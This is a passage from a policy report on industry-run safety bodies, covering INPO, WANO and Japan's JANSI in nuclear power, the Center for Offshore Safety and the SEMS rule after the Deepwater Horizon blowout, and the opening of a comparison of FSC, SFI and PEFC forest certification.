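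| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants | Rose in 2023–24 after two record-low years |
| Workers' total radiation dose | – | One-seventh of the 1980s level | Near the lowest ever |
| Workplace accident rate | – | One-seventh of the 1980s level | Near the lowest ever |

Wallace gives seven shutdowns a year for the 1980s, not six, but the difference hardly matters beside the later fall.

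Progress has slowed on some measures. INPO set out to halve the number of serious events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering between 2021 and 2030, and now describes that goal as "challenging".

### How much of the improvement is due to INPO

Every operator belongs to INPO, so the evidence mostly compares performance before and after INPO. But over the same period the NRC also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and owners closed some reactors. Closing a poor performer raises the industry's average even if no other reactor improves.

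Owners also had their own financial reasons to improve. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who puts the cost of recovering from a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. A utility that learns how to avoid shutdowns will do so without pressure from an industry body. INPO may still have helped by spreading that knowledge, as some researchers think Responsible Care did with knowledge about preventing accidents.

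Deregulation changed these incentives. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies, which earned more when their plants ran more. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after the sales with those that utilities kept. She found that safety did not deteriorate at the reactors that were sold, and that it improved on some measures. INPO membership cannot explain this difference because both groups were members. But the sales began at the end of the 1990s, so they cannot account for earlier gains.

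Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect on the nuclear fleet and found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This agrees with INPO's account, but there were no plants outside INPO against which to check the model's assumptions.

In his case study, Rees argues that INPO turned utilities that had run reactors much like coal plants into a community with shared professional standards. He also points to the threat of sanctions from the NRC, an explanation that fits Peach Bottom better.

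INPO's campaigns on particular types of equipment come closer to testing whether its visits work. Failures of main generators, the machines that produce the electricity, doubled between 1999 and 2003, and the emergency shutdowns they caused rose from about two a year to five. INPO began sending specialist teams in 2004, and by 2007 it thought the trend had stabilised. It later suspended the visits, and in 2016 it resumed monitoring because generator problems were increasing. The visits may have worked, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, because INPO steps in when failures are unusually common. INPO has the data to separate the two explanations, by comparing plants it visited early with similar plants it visited late.

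The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. Wallace counts 400 reactor-years of operation before Three Mile Island, and American plants have since added roughly 4,500 (about 100 reactors for 45 years). If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident in all that time would still have had about an 8 percent chance of falling within the first 400 reactor-years.

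A forecast from the 1980s also suggests that the lack of severe accidents is weak evidence that plants became safer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC commissioner who said in 1985 that the agency saw about a 50-50 chance of another severe accident within twenty years. On those odds, the country had a one-in-four chance of reaching 2025 without one even if plants became no safer. The risk has probably fallen, though, given how much the other indicators improved.

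### What INPO knew about Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, according to Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaigning group. Boric acid in water leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel liner to hold in the reactor's pressurised water. The GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. Nuclear Engineering International reported that government inspectors found evidence that the corrosion dated from at least 1998 and that the plant's owner had missed several chances to notice it.

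INPO's evaluations of the plant from those years are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether its teams saw warning signs. But INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, its lowest rating, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse did not receive one while acid was corroding its lid. In the mid-1990s, after the campaigning group Public Citizen had drawn attention to INPO's reports, the NRC compared its own assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them "in substantial agreement", but that was too early to show what either organisation thought just before 2002.

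INPO knew about the general hazard. Both it and the NRC had increased their oversight since the early 1980s because of leaks of water containing boric acid, and two cases of similar corrosion had occurred in 1987. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the findings of a task force that judged the near miss preventable and blamed the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry for failing to review and follow up on relevant experience. INPO exists partly to do that work for the industry, so the finding is a serious criticism of INPO, even though it covers the whole industry.

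The NRC's inspectors, like INPO's, had missed the problem or failed to act on it. The agency had let the plant delay a shutdown for tube inspections, and the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the case as the worst failure of the oversight system that the NRC had introduced two years earlier.

INPO responded by requiring every plant to discuss the case with its managers, assess its own safety culture and investigate any abnormal condition it could not readily explain. From 2003, specialist teams also checked plants for this kind of corrosion. In 2007, INPO reported that plants were finding deterioration before it caused leaks.

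### How far the NRC relies on INPO

Critics have long argued that INPO gives the regulator an excuse to do less. The Project On Government Oversight quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The complaint was too sweeping, since the NRC closed Peach Bottom that year against the owner's wishes, and its order brought changes that INPO's warnings had not.

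The NRC relies on operating data that INPO collects and accepts INPO's accreditation of training, which a former NRC official told Camacho amounted to delegating some of its authority. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The agency is cutting back oversight at the White House's direction, and Nieh has defended a plan for fewer inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong.

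INPO examines some things, such as leadership, more closely than the NRC does, and it can push a plant well beyond the legal minimum. Dropping duplicate inspections may therefore do little harm to safety. But INPO cannot order a plant to close, and the public cannot see its ratings. Because the two organisations share data, an error in a plant's reports can also mislead both. INPO built its record while a regulator could shut down any plant that ignored INPO, so that record is a poor guide to how well it would work alongside a weaker NRC.

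## Copying INPO abroad and extending it to new reactor firms

Nuclear operators have set up two organizations modeled on INPO, a worldwide association in 1989 and a Japanese institute in 2012. INPO is now trying to recruit American reactor start-ups. Its inspections and executive meetings have been fairly easy to reproduce, but its power over its members has not been, because it depended on an insurer and a regulator that operators in other countries did not share. Reviewers from other operators visited Fukushima Daiichi four times before the 2011 accident.

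### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, operators in many countries concluded that an accident at one plant would hurt them all, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. A London office oversees regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. INPO represents WANO in the United States and often supplies the leaders of WANO's review teams, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

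WANO's peer reviews, like INPO's, use experts from other members' plants and stay confidential. They were infrequent for many years, and an early goal was to cover half of all plants by 2000. In *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a talk given a few months after the Fukushima accident, WANO's managing director, Felgate (2011), reported that WANO had reviewed every station at least once and aimed to return every six years. But 21 stations had missed that goal, some going 10 to 13 years between reviews. Members were also supposed to report at least one event per reactor per year, but they reported none for about 30 reactors. They also made poor use of the reports WANO did receive. Felgate said 62 percent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to lessons already available.

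WANO had little power to change this. International cooperation after Chernobyl remained voluntary because no country would let outsiders police its plants, according to Breaking Energy's *Fukushima Meltdown Didn't Have to Happen* (2012). WANO's members answer to a different regulator in each country and have no common insurer, unlike INPO's members. An operator expelled from WANO could keep running its plants under its national licence.

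WANO also had far fewer people per reactor than INPO. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it had 170 staff for about 440 reactors in 2011. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has about 360, including employees on loan from utilities, for 95 American reactors and some foreign ones.

### Four reviews of Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three cores melted. WANO had reviewed the plant twice, and so had a Japanese industry institute, according to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) from the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The reviewers' findings mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control.

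TEPCO acknowledged that its staff had learned little from reviews and audits. One was always under way, so employees tried to avoid findings and dealt neatly with the ones they got. The admission is specific and embarrassing, which makes it fairly credible, though the company may have wanted to look contrite because critics had dismissed its earlier report on the accident as self-justification.

TEPCO had several warnings about flooding. In 1991 seawater leaked from a corroded pipe into the building beside Unit 1 and disabled an emergency diesel generator. TEPCO's engineers gave Unit 6 and later reactors physically separate emergency power systems but left the older units alone, apparently because staff thought the work would cost too much. In 2008 preliminary simulations suggested that the company had seriously underestimated the tsunami risk. Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that TEPCO did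 not follow up on the simulations and did not tell the regulator about them until March 7, 2011, four days before the accident.

Reviewers could have noticed the difference in emergency power by comparing the older reactors with Unit 6 on the same site. But WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and largely ignored its design. A month after the accident, WANO's chairman said the association had applied the lessons of past disasters to operations but not yet to design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

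In his talk that August, Felgate asked his audience, "Did WANO fail?" WANO later maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. That distinction is hard to accept because WANO's members decided what its reviewers would examine.

Plants outside Japan had the same weaknesses. Six days after the tsunami, WANO told every member to check whether it could cope with a flood, an earthquake or a total loss of power. All of them replied except the two Fukushima plants. After two decades of peer review, members still reported 218 gaps involving equipment needed in an earthquake but not rated to withstand one, and 203 involving procedures they had to write, revise or put into use.

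Sharing information had not been enough either. European countries strengthened their plants against extreme natural events after a 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Japanese operators knew about the flood. As a precaution against terrorism, the US NRC had ordered plants to prepare ways of cooling a reactor after a large fire or explosion. TEPCO counted its failure to learn from this order among its mistakes. The American protection came from the regulator, although the United States also had INPO.

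Japan's regulator did much less about such hazards. It failed to review TEPCO's simulations, and Japan largely ignored a 2008 finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, that its inspection system was inadequate, according to Insurance Journal (2016). The regulator could punish companies, though. When TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had covered up problems, the regulator suspended Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi for a year, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut all its reactors for new checks. TEPCO later wrote that its response to the scandal had encouraged staff to put manuals above everything else. The threat of a shutdown had led the company to keep better records, but not to question whether its plants could survive a tsunami.

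### What WANO changed afterwards

WANO's members unanimously approved reforms in October 2011. Reviews would take place every four years, with a follow-up halfway, which is close to INPO's schedule. They would also cover severe accidents, emergency planning, stored fuel and some aspects of design. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) reports two more changes that INPO's history suggests are important: a review of every member's headquarters within six years, and some form of grading. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) reports that there would be "sanctions to apply for non-compliance" but does not identify them.

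As of 2013, WANO planned to have nearly 400 staff the following year. Its Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres needed more people to meet the new schedule; Atlanta, which works closely with INPO, was not listed among them. Nuclear Engineering International also reports that members had not agreed how far the design reviews should go, and that WANO's new chairman, Jacques Regaldo, rejected a proposal to publish review reports. He argued that "people say things differently when they know what they say is public." He also would not release the results of WANO's review of its own offices.

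Regaldo said that every reactor now reported events, and took this as a sign of a better safety culture. But a plant can report minor events and hide a serious one. In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all AC power for twelve minutes during a refuelling shutdown. Felgate says the station manager concealed this from the regulator and his own company.

There is more published evidence of WANO's activity since the reforms than of the reforms' effect on safety. WANO has completed more than 1,000 reviews. The IAEA runs similar reviews at governments' invitation, and its analysis of 35 follow-up visits from 2012 to 2018 found that operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95 percent of the findings. This shows that plants respond to reviewers, but TEPCO did too, so it is weak evidence that reviews improve safety. A better test would compare the 21 stations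 that had waited too long for a review with similar stations reviewed on time, before and after WANO caught up. WANO has the data for this but keeps its reports confidential.

WANO has also begun collecting about 60 performance indicators every quarter from each of its members' 400 or more reactors. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* explains that the indicators include growing maintenance backlogs and other early signs of decline. INPO, which has long monitored American plants between visits, helped WANO develop the system. It should help WANO find poorly run plants sooner, but it would probably not have revealed that a well-run plant was built too close to sea level.

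### Japan's two institutes

The Japanese institute that reviewed Fukushima Daiichi grew out of the response to a 1999 accident. Workers at a uranium-processing plant run by JCO took an illegal shortcut and started a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. Thirty-six companies then formed a network to review one another's safety. In 2005, after TEPCO's cover-ups damaged public trust, the industry merged the network into the new Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), which also wrote technical standards.

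In November 2012 operators replaced JANTI with the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which was modelled on INPO and had more authority than its predecessor. A presentation by JANSI (2013) describes the design. The chief executives of all the operators meet about four times a year. JANSI's chairman gives them his recommendations in person, and they commit to improvements in front of one another, which JANSI calls "peer pressure". The chairman alone approves technical judgements, so operators cannot soften them. Review teams spend about two weeks at a plant and return two years later, and a senior representative visits each plant in between.

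In April 2013, JANSI had about 140 staff for Japan's roughly 50 reactors, a ratio much closer to INPO's than WANO's was. But nearly all those reactors were shut down, so reviewers had little normal operation to observe.

The presentation mentions neither plant ratings nor any effect on insurance premiums. INPO started without ratings and added them four years later, so the presentation, which describes JANSI's beginnings, may not reflect how it works now. The table compares the three organisations.

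| | INPO | WANO | JANSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1979 | 1989 | 2012 |
| Accident behind it | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
| Visits to a plant | About every two years | Review every four years since the reforms, with a follow-up at two | Review, then a follow-up after two years |
| Plant ratings | 1 to 5, since 1983 | Part of the 2011 reforms | None in the 2013 design |
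| Insurance | Insurer sees the reports | No common insurer | No link in the 2013 design |
| Regulator | One, with the power to close plants | A different one in each country | One, reformed in 2012 |

Peer pressure may not stop an operator from misleading its regulator. In a later case, Japan Atomic Power rewrote geological data from boreholes at its Tsuruga site while seeking permission to restart the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The NRA, the regulator that Japan created after Fukushima, confirmed this in its 2020 fiscal year. In October 2022 the NRA rated the breach one level above minor because of its significant impact on the regulator's work. JANSI's reviewers may never have seen the documents, which were part of an application to the regulator, so the case is not strong evidence that JANSI's reviews are poor. It does show that such conduct was still possible years after the industry had committed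 itself to a questioning attitude.

The new regulator had fewer inspectors than its American counterpart. In 2016 an official told reporters that on-site inspections averaged 168 hours a year at each Japanese plant, compared with 2,000 at each American one. But Japan's operators needed the regulator's approval to restart their reactors, which gave it great influence over them. Any improvement in Japanese safety since 2012 could therefore be due more to this requirement than to JANSI.

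### American reactor start-ups

INPO now faces a similar problem at home with new reactor companies. The US Energy Department runs a pilot programme for new reactor designs and aims to start the first fission reactions by July 4, 2026. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine participating companies, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

None of the other eight refused outright. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible but would not commit. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying what they planned, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. Aalo gave the most detailed reason, saying it could not fully commit to INPO's framework until it understood how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, which are much smaller than existing plants.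 It said it would use INPO's best practices in the meantime.

Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that start-ups question any cost that does not directly add to profit. Unlike utilities, a company that has never run a reactor has not seen firsthand how INPO's advice makes plants more reliable.

A flat fee per reactor would also be harder on small reactors. If INPO charged $1 million a year for each reactor, slightly less than its present budget per American reactor, the fee would add about 13 cents to the cost of a megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and about $13 at a 10-megawatt one, assuming both ran 90 percent of the time. An extra $13 would be a serious burden for a company trying to sell cheap power, so INPO would have to charge much less for small reactors or provide fewer services to their operators.

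Competition is another obstacle. The utilities that founded INPO mostly served separate regions, so they had little to lose by showing one another their control rooms. Reactor start-ups compete for investors and customers and want to protect their designs. INPO has been negotiating non-disclosure agreements so that it can talk to them.

Jeff Place, an INPO executive, disputes that newcomers are staying away. Eleven suppliers had joined the programme by April 2026, including TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. It had also invited new firms to join an advisory committee and suggest changes to its methods. Place acknowledged that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but said it had helped China bring a new type of gas-cooled reactor into operation.

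Many start-ups still have only designs on paper, so few have a plant for INPO to evaluate. The low number in the programme is therefore little guide to how safely they will operate. A greater worry is that some of the pressures on utilities to belong to INPO are missing for these firms. A company that licenses a reactor through the usual NRC process must meet the NRC's training rule, and INPO's accreditation is an accepted way to do so. The pilot reactors can start with the Energy Department's authorisation instead. Place said in January 2026 that INPO's role there was "less clear". Some start-ups also plan to own their reactors, so no utility will be buying them and insisting on INPO's standards, as chemical manufacturers insisted on standards from their distributors.

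An accident at a start-up could still damage the whole industry. A company with one small reactor can lose only what it owns, while utilities with large fleets could lose far more if the public turned against nuclear power. Utilities therefore have a reason to subsidise start-ups' membership in INPO. The NRC also has a reason to insist on something equivalent to membership before it reduces inspections, because it defends that plan by citing the safety culture of companies already in INPO. Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that whether new companies would be part of INPO was still under discussion.

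### What INPO had at home

INPO's founders all owned expensive plants that a regulator could close, and they soon shared an insurer that could read INPO's reports. They also had little commercial reason to hide problems from one another. None of these conditions held across all of WANO's members. Japan had a single regulator and a small group of operators, but neither the regulator nor the reviewers pressed TEPCO hard about tsunami risk before the 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi.

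INPO and its two copies are too few cases to show which condition matters most. The Fukushima accident does suggest that frequent visits would not have been enough, because reviewers also need to examine the right risks and someone must be able to make the company act. The corrosion at Davis-Besse showed that INPO can have these weaknesses too.

In April 2018, thirty countries that had never had nuclear power were at least considering it, and four were already building their first plant, according to Budnitz, Rogner and Shihab-Eldin in *Expansion of Nuclear Power Technology to New Countries*. They argue that such countries need a competent, independent national regulator, supported by a stronger international system. WANO reviews new plants before they load fuel, which can give an inexperienced operator valuable advice. But if the operator ignores the advice, only its own government can stop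 it from starting the reactor.

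## Offshore drilling before and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout

Until 2010, the federal agency with authority over all drilling in US offshore waters took many of its safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, which also lobbied against stricter rules. In 1993 API published a voluntary code for managing safety, which the government made compulsory only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. The industry then set up a safety centre inside API. Serious injuries have since become rarer, but crews lost control of wells more often in 2020–24 than in the five years before. The published data cannot separate the centre's effect from that of the compulsory code.

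### A voluntary code and the regulator that waited for it

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased offshore tracts to oil companies and policed safety on them, considered acting on safety management in 1991. API asked it to wait while the industry wrote its own standard, and MMS agreed, according to the presidential commission on the blowout, as quoted by the campaign group Oil Change International. The resulting standard, *Recommended Practice 75* (RP 75), describes how a company should identify hazards, write operating procedures and maintain critical equipment. The first edition did not cover drilling rigs.

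It is unclear how many operators followed RP 75 while it was voluntary. Some large companies had similar systems, including Exxon, which introduced one in 1992 after the Exxon Valdez spill. But the first audits the government required, between 2012 and 2014, showed that operators were only beginning to establish such systems, according to the regulator's own review, BSEE (2024). This suggests that operators had often adopted RP 75 only superficially, although a company could have worked safely without the paperwork that auditors expected.

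MMS reconsidered a compulsory rule in 2006. In 2009 it proposed to require four of RP 75's thirteen elements, because its analysis of accidents had often found poor awareness of risk and poor discipline. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, API opposed a compulsory system for years. Many of the same companies already used such systems in the North Sea and Canada. Between 2004 and 2009, American offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. European countries differ in other ways too, but the dangers of drilling alone can't easily explain the gap.

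API's two roles also affected how strict its standards were. One industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost every operator could already meet. Standards like that change little, and because the government copied them into its regulations, the regulations were weak too. No meaningful federal rule covered cementing a well or the pressure test that checks whether oil and gas can leak into it.

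### The blowout and the commission's diagnosis

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the Coast Guard estimated the spill at about 4.9 million barrels. BP was in charge of the well, and its contractor Transocean ran the rig. Another contractor, Halliburton, supplied the cement, which had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests.

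BP had reported cutting injuries and spills by about 75 percent since 1999, and its recent drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. The commission concluded that BP had focused on personal accidents, such as falls, and neglected the control of fires, leaks and explosions. A club that ranked its members by injury rates might have given BP a good score.

The commission saw the accident as evidence of wider problems in the industry, since the contractors that made some of the mistakes worked for much of it. In a survey that Transocean commissioned weeks before the blowout, 46 percent of crew members thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

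### The proposal for an oil industry INPO

The commission called for a stronger regulator and an industry safety institute like INPO. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say the proposed institute was modeled on Responsible Care, which the commission did discuss, but the institute's design follows INPO's.

The institute's staff, joined by experts on loan from member companies, would audit each company's safety culture, starting with the riskiest operations. Companies would adopt the institute's standards and impose them on their contractors, and might have to report their audit scores to their directors and insurers. The commission insisted that the institute operate apart from API because the commission did not think the public would trust a safety body controlled by a lobbying group. It also noted that the government, which manages offshore oil on the public's behalf, could make membership a condition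 of drilling.

The commission expected several differences between the two industries to cause trouble:

- INPO had 26 member utilities, whereas 91 companies reported safety data to the offshore regulator for 2010. They ranged from global oil companies to small independents, and contractors did most of the work.
- Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs. Drilling rigs move between wells with different geology and equipment.
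- Oil companies compete with one another, so they may not want rivals' experts to see their technology, and they worry that joint action could break antitrust law.

The commission said the two industries share a fear of a common fate, since one company's blowout can hurt every oil company. But its discussion of liability suggests that oil companies do not feel this fear equally. Federal law capped most companies' liability for spill damages at $75 million, though not for clean-up costs or in cases of gross negligence. Smaller producers feared that they could not afford the insurance they would need if Congress raised the cap. Like a reactor start-up, a small oil company has less at stake than a large one, which could have idle wells across the Gulf if the government stopped drilling after another company's accident.

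The commission's list of differences omits insurance, which matters a great deal. Offshore operators had no shared insurer like the one that sees INPO's ratings. The commission mentioned mutual funds to pool the risk of spills, but only as a proposal whose effect nobody knew.

The commission may also have overestimated what INPO could do alone. It wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC to close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but the NRC ordered the closure after a report from General Electric's engineers.

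### The Center for Offshore Safety and the compulsory rule

API rejected the criticism of the whole industry. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, its spokesman Erik Milito said the criticism did "a great disservice" to the people who worked in the industry, and API said it was developing its own safety programme for deepwater drilling. The industry then placed its new Center for Offshore Safety inside API, which the commission had specifically advised against.

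Some outside experts doubted that the industry's efforts would last. A report released in December 2011, apparently an early version of the National Academies' study of the blowout, noted that companies had cut and outsourced research over the previous twenty years. Most of the remaining research was about finding and producing oil, not safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011).

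The Center for Offshore Safety publishes audit protocols, guidance and annual reports, and issues certificates for companies' safety-management systems. Its members accounted for 78 percent of American offshore activity in 2024, a figure that Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, found consistent with federal data on hours worked. The blog credits the Center with strengthening members' management systems and spreading good practice, but says the Center's voluntary data are too incomplete and inaccurate to support firm conclusions about members' safety.

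The government meanwhile made RP 75 compulsory. In October 2010 it issued a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS) covering all thirteen elements. In 2013 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which had taken over enforcing offshore safety, added four more elements, including workers' authority to stop unsafe work, and required accredited outside auditors from June 2015. Operators need an audit within two years of starting and every three years thereafter, and the auditors must visit 15 percent of an operator's facilities.

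The federal rule, eCFR's *30 CFR Part 250 Subpart S*, includes the Center's documents and requires an operator's programme to "meet or exceed" RP 75. The regulator therefore still relies on industry standards, but an operator that ignores RP 75 now breaks the law.

Writing a private standard into law can also tie the law to an outdated edition. The rule refers to RP 75's third edition, from 2004. API published a fourth in December 2019 that covers risk management more thoroughly, but the audits BSEE reviewed in 2024 still had to use the third.

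### What the audits found

BSEE's review covers audits up to 2023. The average audit found 9.4 deficiencies in 2014–17, 9.2 in 2017–20 and 7.8 in the latest cycle.

Nearly all the improvement came in the twelve areas that BSEE considers less troublesome, where the average fell from 4.8 to 2.9. In the five areas closely tied to accidents (hazard analysis, operating procedures, safe work practices, equipment maintenance and the handling of changes), it rose from 4.7 to 4.9, and BSEE describes progress there as "stalled". Four of these five were the elements that MMS had wanted to make compulsory in 2009.

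Some of the overall decline may have happened only because companies with weaker systems disappeared. The number of audit reports fell from 60 to 50 between the second and fourth cycles, mainly because companies merged.

Many operators proposed remedies, such as correcting a document or restocking protective equipment, that did not address the cause of the problem. BSEE also noticed that some auditors repeated nearly identical general praise in many of their reports.

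The biggest gap is in the auditing of drilling rigs, the kind of facility where the blowout happened. Of the 48 rigs active in early 2023, 24 had never been included in a SEMS audit. Operators told BSEE that a newly hired rig has little to audit and that a rig about to leave is not worth auditing. The current rules may not allow BSEE to overrule them. INPO was visiting 66 nuclear sites every two years when the commission wrote its report, so a club with INPO's resources and authority could have inspected all 48 rigs.

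### Accidents since 2010

The table averages figures from BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025). A loss of well control is an uncontrolled flow of oil, gas or other fluid. One destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, though most are far smaller. A well operation is a new well or a job done on a well without a rig. Serious injuries are those that keep people off work or off their normal duties.

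| | 2010–14 | 2015–19 | 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of well control (approximate number) | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| Losses of well control per million drilling hours | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Losses of well control per 1,000 well operations | 9.7 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Deaths per 100 million hours worked | 3.1 (1.2 without Deepwater Horizon) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Serious injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.32 (2023–24 only) |
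| Fires per 100 platforms and rigs | 4.0 | 3.7 | 7.9 |

The first ten years look like a success on most measures, but the later figures are worse. Crews lost control of a well four times in 2021, five times in each of the next two years, and not at all in 2024. The rise since 2015–19 is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The latest rate is higher per hour than in 2010–14 but lower per well operation, because companies now spend less than half as many hours on each operation. The mix of jobs may also have changed, so we can't tell from either measure whether drilling has become safer since the blowout.

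The death rates are based on only six deaths in 2015–19 and seven in 2020–24, and they exclude helicopter, diving and lifeboat accidents. The rise in fires partly reflects a change in reporting. In 2019 BSEE clarified that soot, charring or a smell can be evidence of a reportable fire, and 64 percent of the fires operators reported in 2024 were in the lowest severity category, which involves no flame.

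Serious injuries fell mainly between 2010 and 2015 and then levelled off. The table omits injuries for 2020–22 because some operators included COVID cases. BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) gives figures for 2025 that work out at 0.22 serious injuries per 200,000 hours, about half the 2010 rate and the lowest in the series. But BP's record before the blowout shows that a falling injury rate may reveal little about the risk of a disaster.

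### Crediting the club or the rule

Companies did not have to report their injuries and hours worked to the regulator before 2010, so there is no reliable earlier trend for comparison. The compulsory rule, the Center and new drilling regulations also arrived at nearly the same time.

The Center's first annual report recorded no deaths and no losses of well control among its members in the deepwater Gulf in 2013, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015). BSEE's rate for that year implies about seven losses of well control in all federal waters. But these may all have happened in shallow water, where members may have done no better than other operators. Members might also have been safer than other operators before they joined.

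Comparing members with non-members would be a better test, because the rule applies to both. BSEE already collects each company's hours and injuries every year, so a researcher who knew when each company joined could check whether its injury rate then fell faster than the rates of operators that stayed out. The small number of non-members would make the estimate less precise, and losses of well control would be too rare to use.

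API wrote RP 75, and the Center supplied much of the auditing method. But RP 75 was voluntary for seventeen years, and only the rule brought in the whole industry. By mid-2014 the regulator had audit reports from 96 percent of the companies operating offshore. It is much less certain whether those audits prevented accidents.

### The rules in 2026

BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) lists a planned revision of the SEMS rule that would adopt RP 75's fourth edition, change the audit requirements and cover cybersecurity. It also includes a proposal for all future offshore rules to expire after five years unless the government extends them, so a new SEMS rule could lapse through inaction.

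Other proposals were made in response to the government's drive to reduce regulation. In February 2026 BSEE proposed changes to its 2023 rule on well control and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. In August the Interior Department (2026) proposed revising the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including those on real-time monitoring of blowout preventers. It gave the public until October 5 to comment.

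After the blowout, the government dissolved MMS, partly because its missions conflicted, and eventually gave leasing and safety to separate bureaus. On July 10, 2026, the Interior Department merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that critics say this undoes an important reform. The department had promised in April to maintain "all existing regulatory protections". The merger does not repeal the SEMS rule, but it puts the officials who enforce it back in the same agency as those who lease the tracts.

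If the government stopped enforcing the rule, the Center could still press its members to follow RP 75, but it would have no power over non-members, which carried out about a fifth of offshore activity in 2024.

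## Industry-run and NGO-backed forest certification compared

In forestry, industry associations and environmental groups back rival certification schemes, sometimes in the same country and on similar land. Researchers can therefore ask whether a code works better when outsiders help write it. In Chile, companies cleared less natural forest under the scheme that environmental groups helped write than under the industry's own. In Sweden, neither scheme made a detectable difference. Most other studies compare one scheme with no certification, and their results are mixed.

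### Who writes the rules

Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, after governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a treaty against deforestation. *'Glocalizing' land-use and forest governance in the tropics* describes the FSC as an alternative to boycotts. Buyers could keep buying wood but choose it from well-managed forests. FSC members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers of equal weight, so timber companies cannot outvote the others.

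The FSC's standard consists of ten principles, on subjects such as workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value, with dozens of more detailed criteria. More than two dozen countries had adapted it to local conditions by 2015, according to Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*

The American forest industry's trade association ran its own code, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). This is presumably the pulp and paper programme in Lenox and Nash's comparison of which firms join such programmes. European forest owners, many with small holdings, founded a third body in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its requirements, including the SFI and the Chilean industry's CERTFOR.

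| | FSC | SFI | PEFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental groups, timber businesses and others | US forest industry association | European forest owners |
| Who decides | Three chambers with equal votes | The association at first; now a separate board | National member bodies |
| Outside audit | Required from the start | Optional at first; now required for certification | Required of the schemes it endorses |
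| Worst sanction | Loss of the certificate | Expulsion from the association at first; now loss of the certificate | Loss of the certificate |

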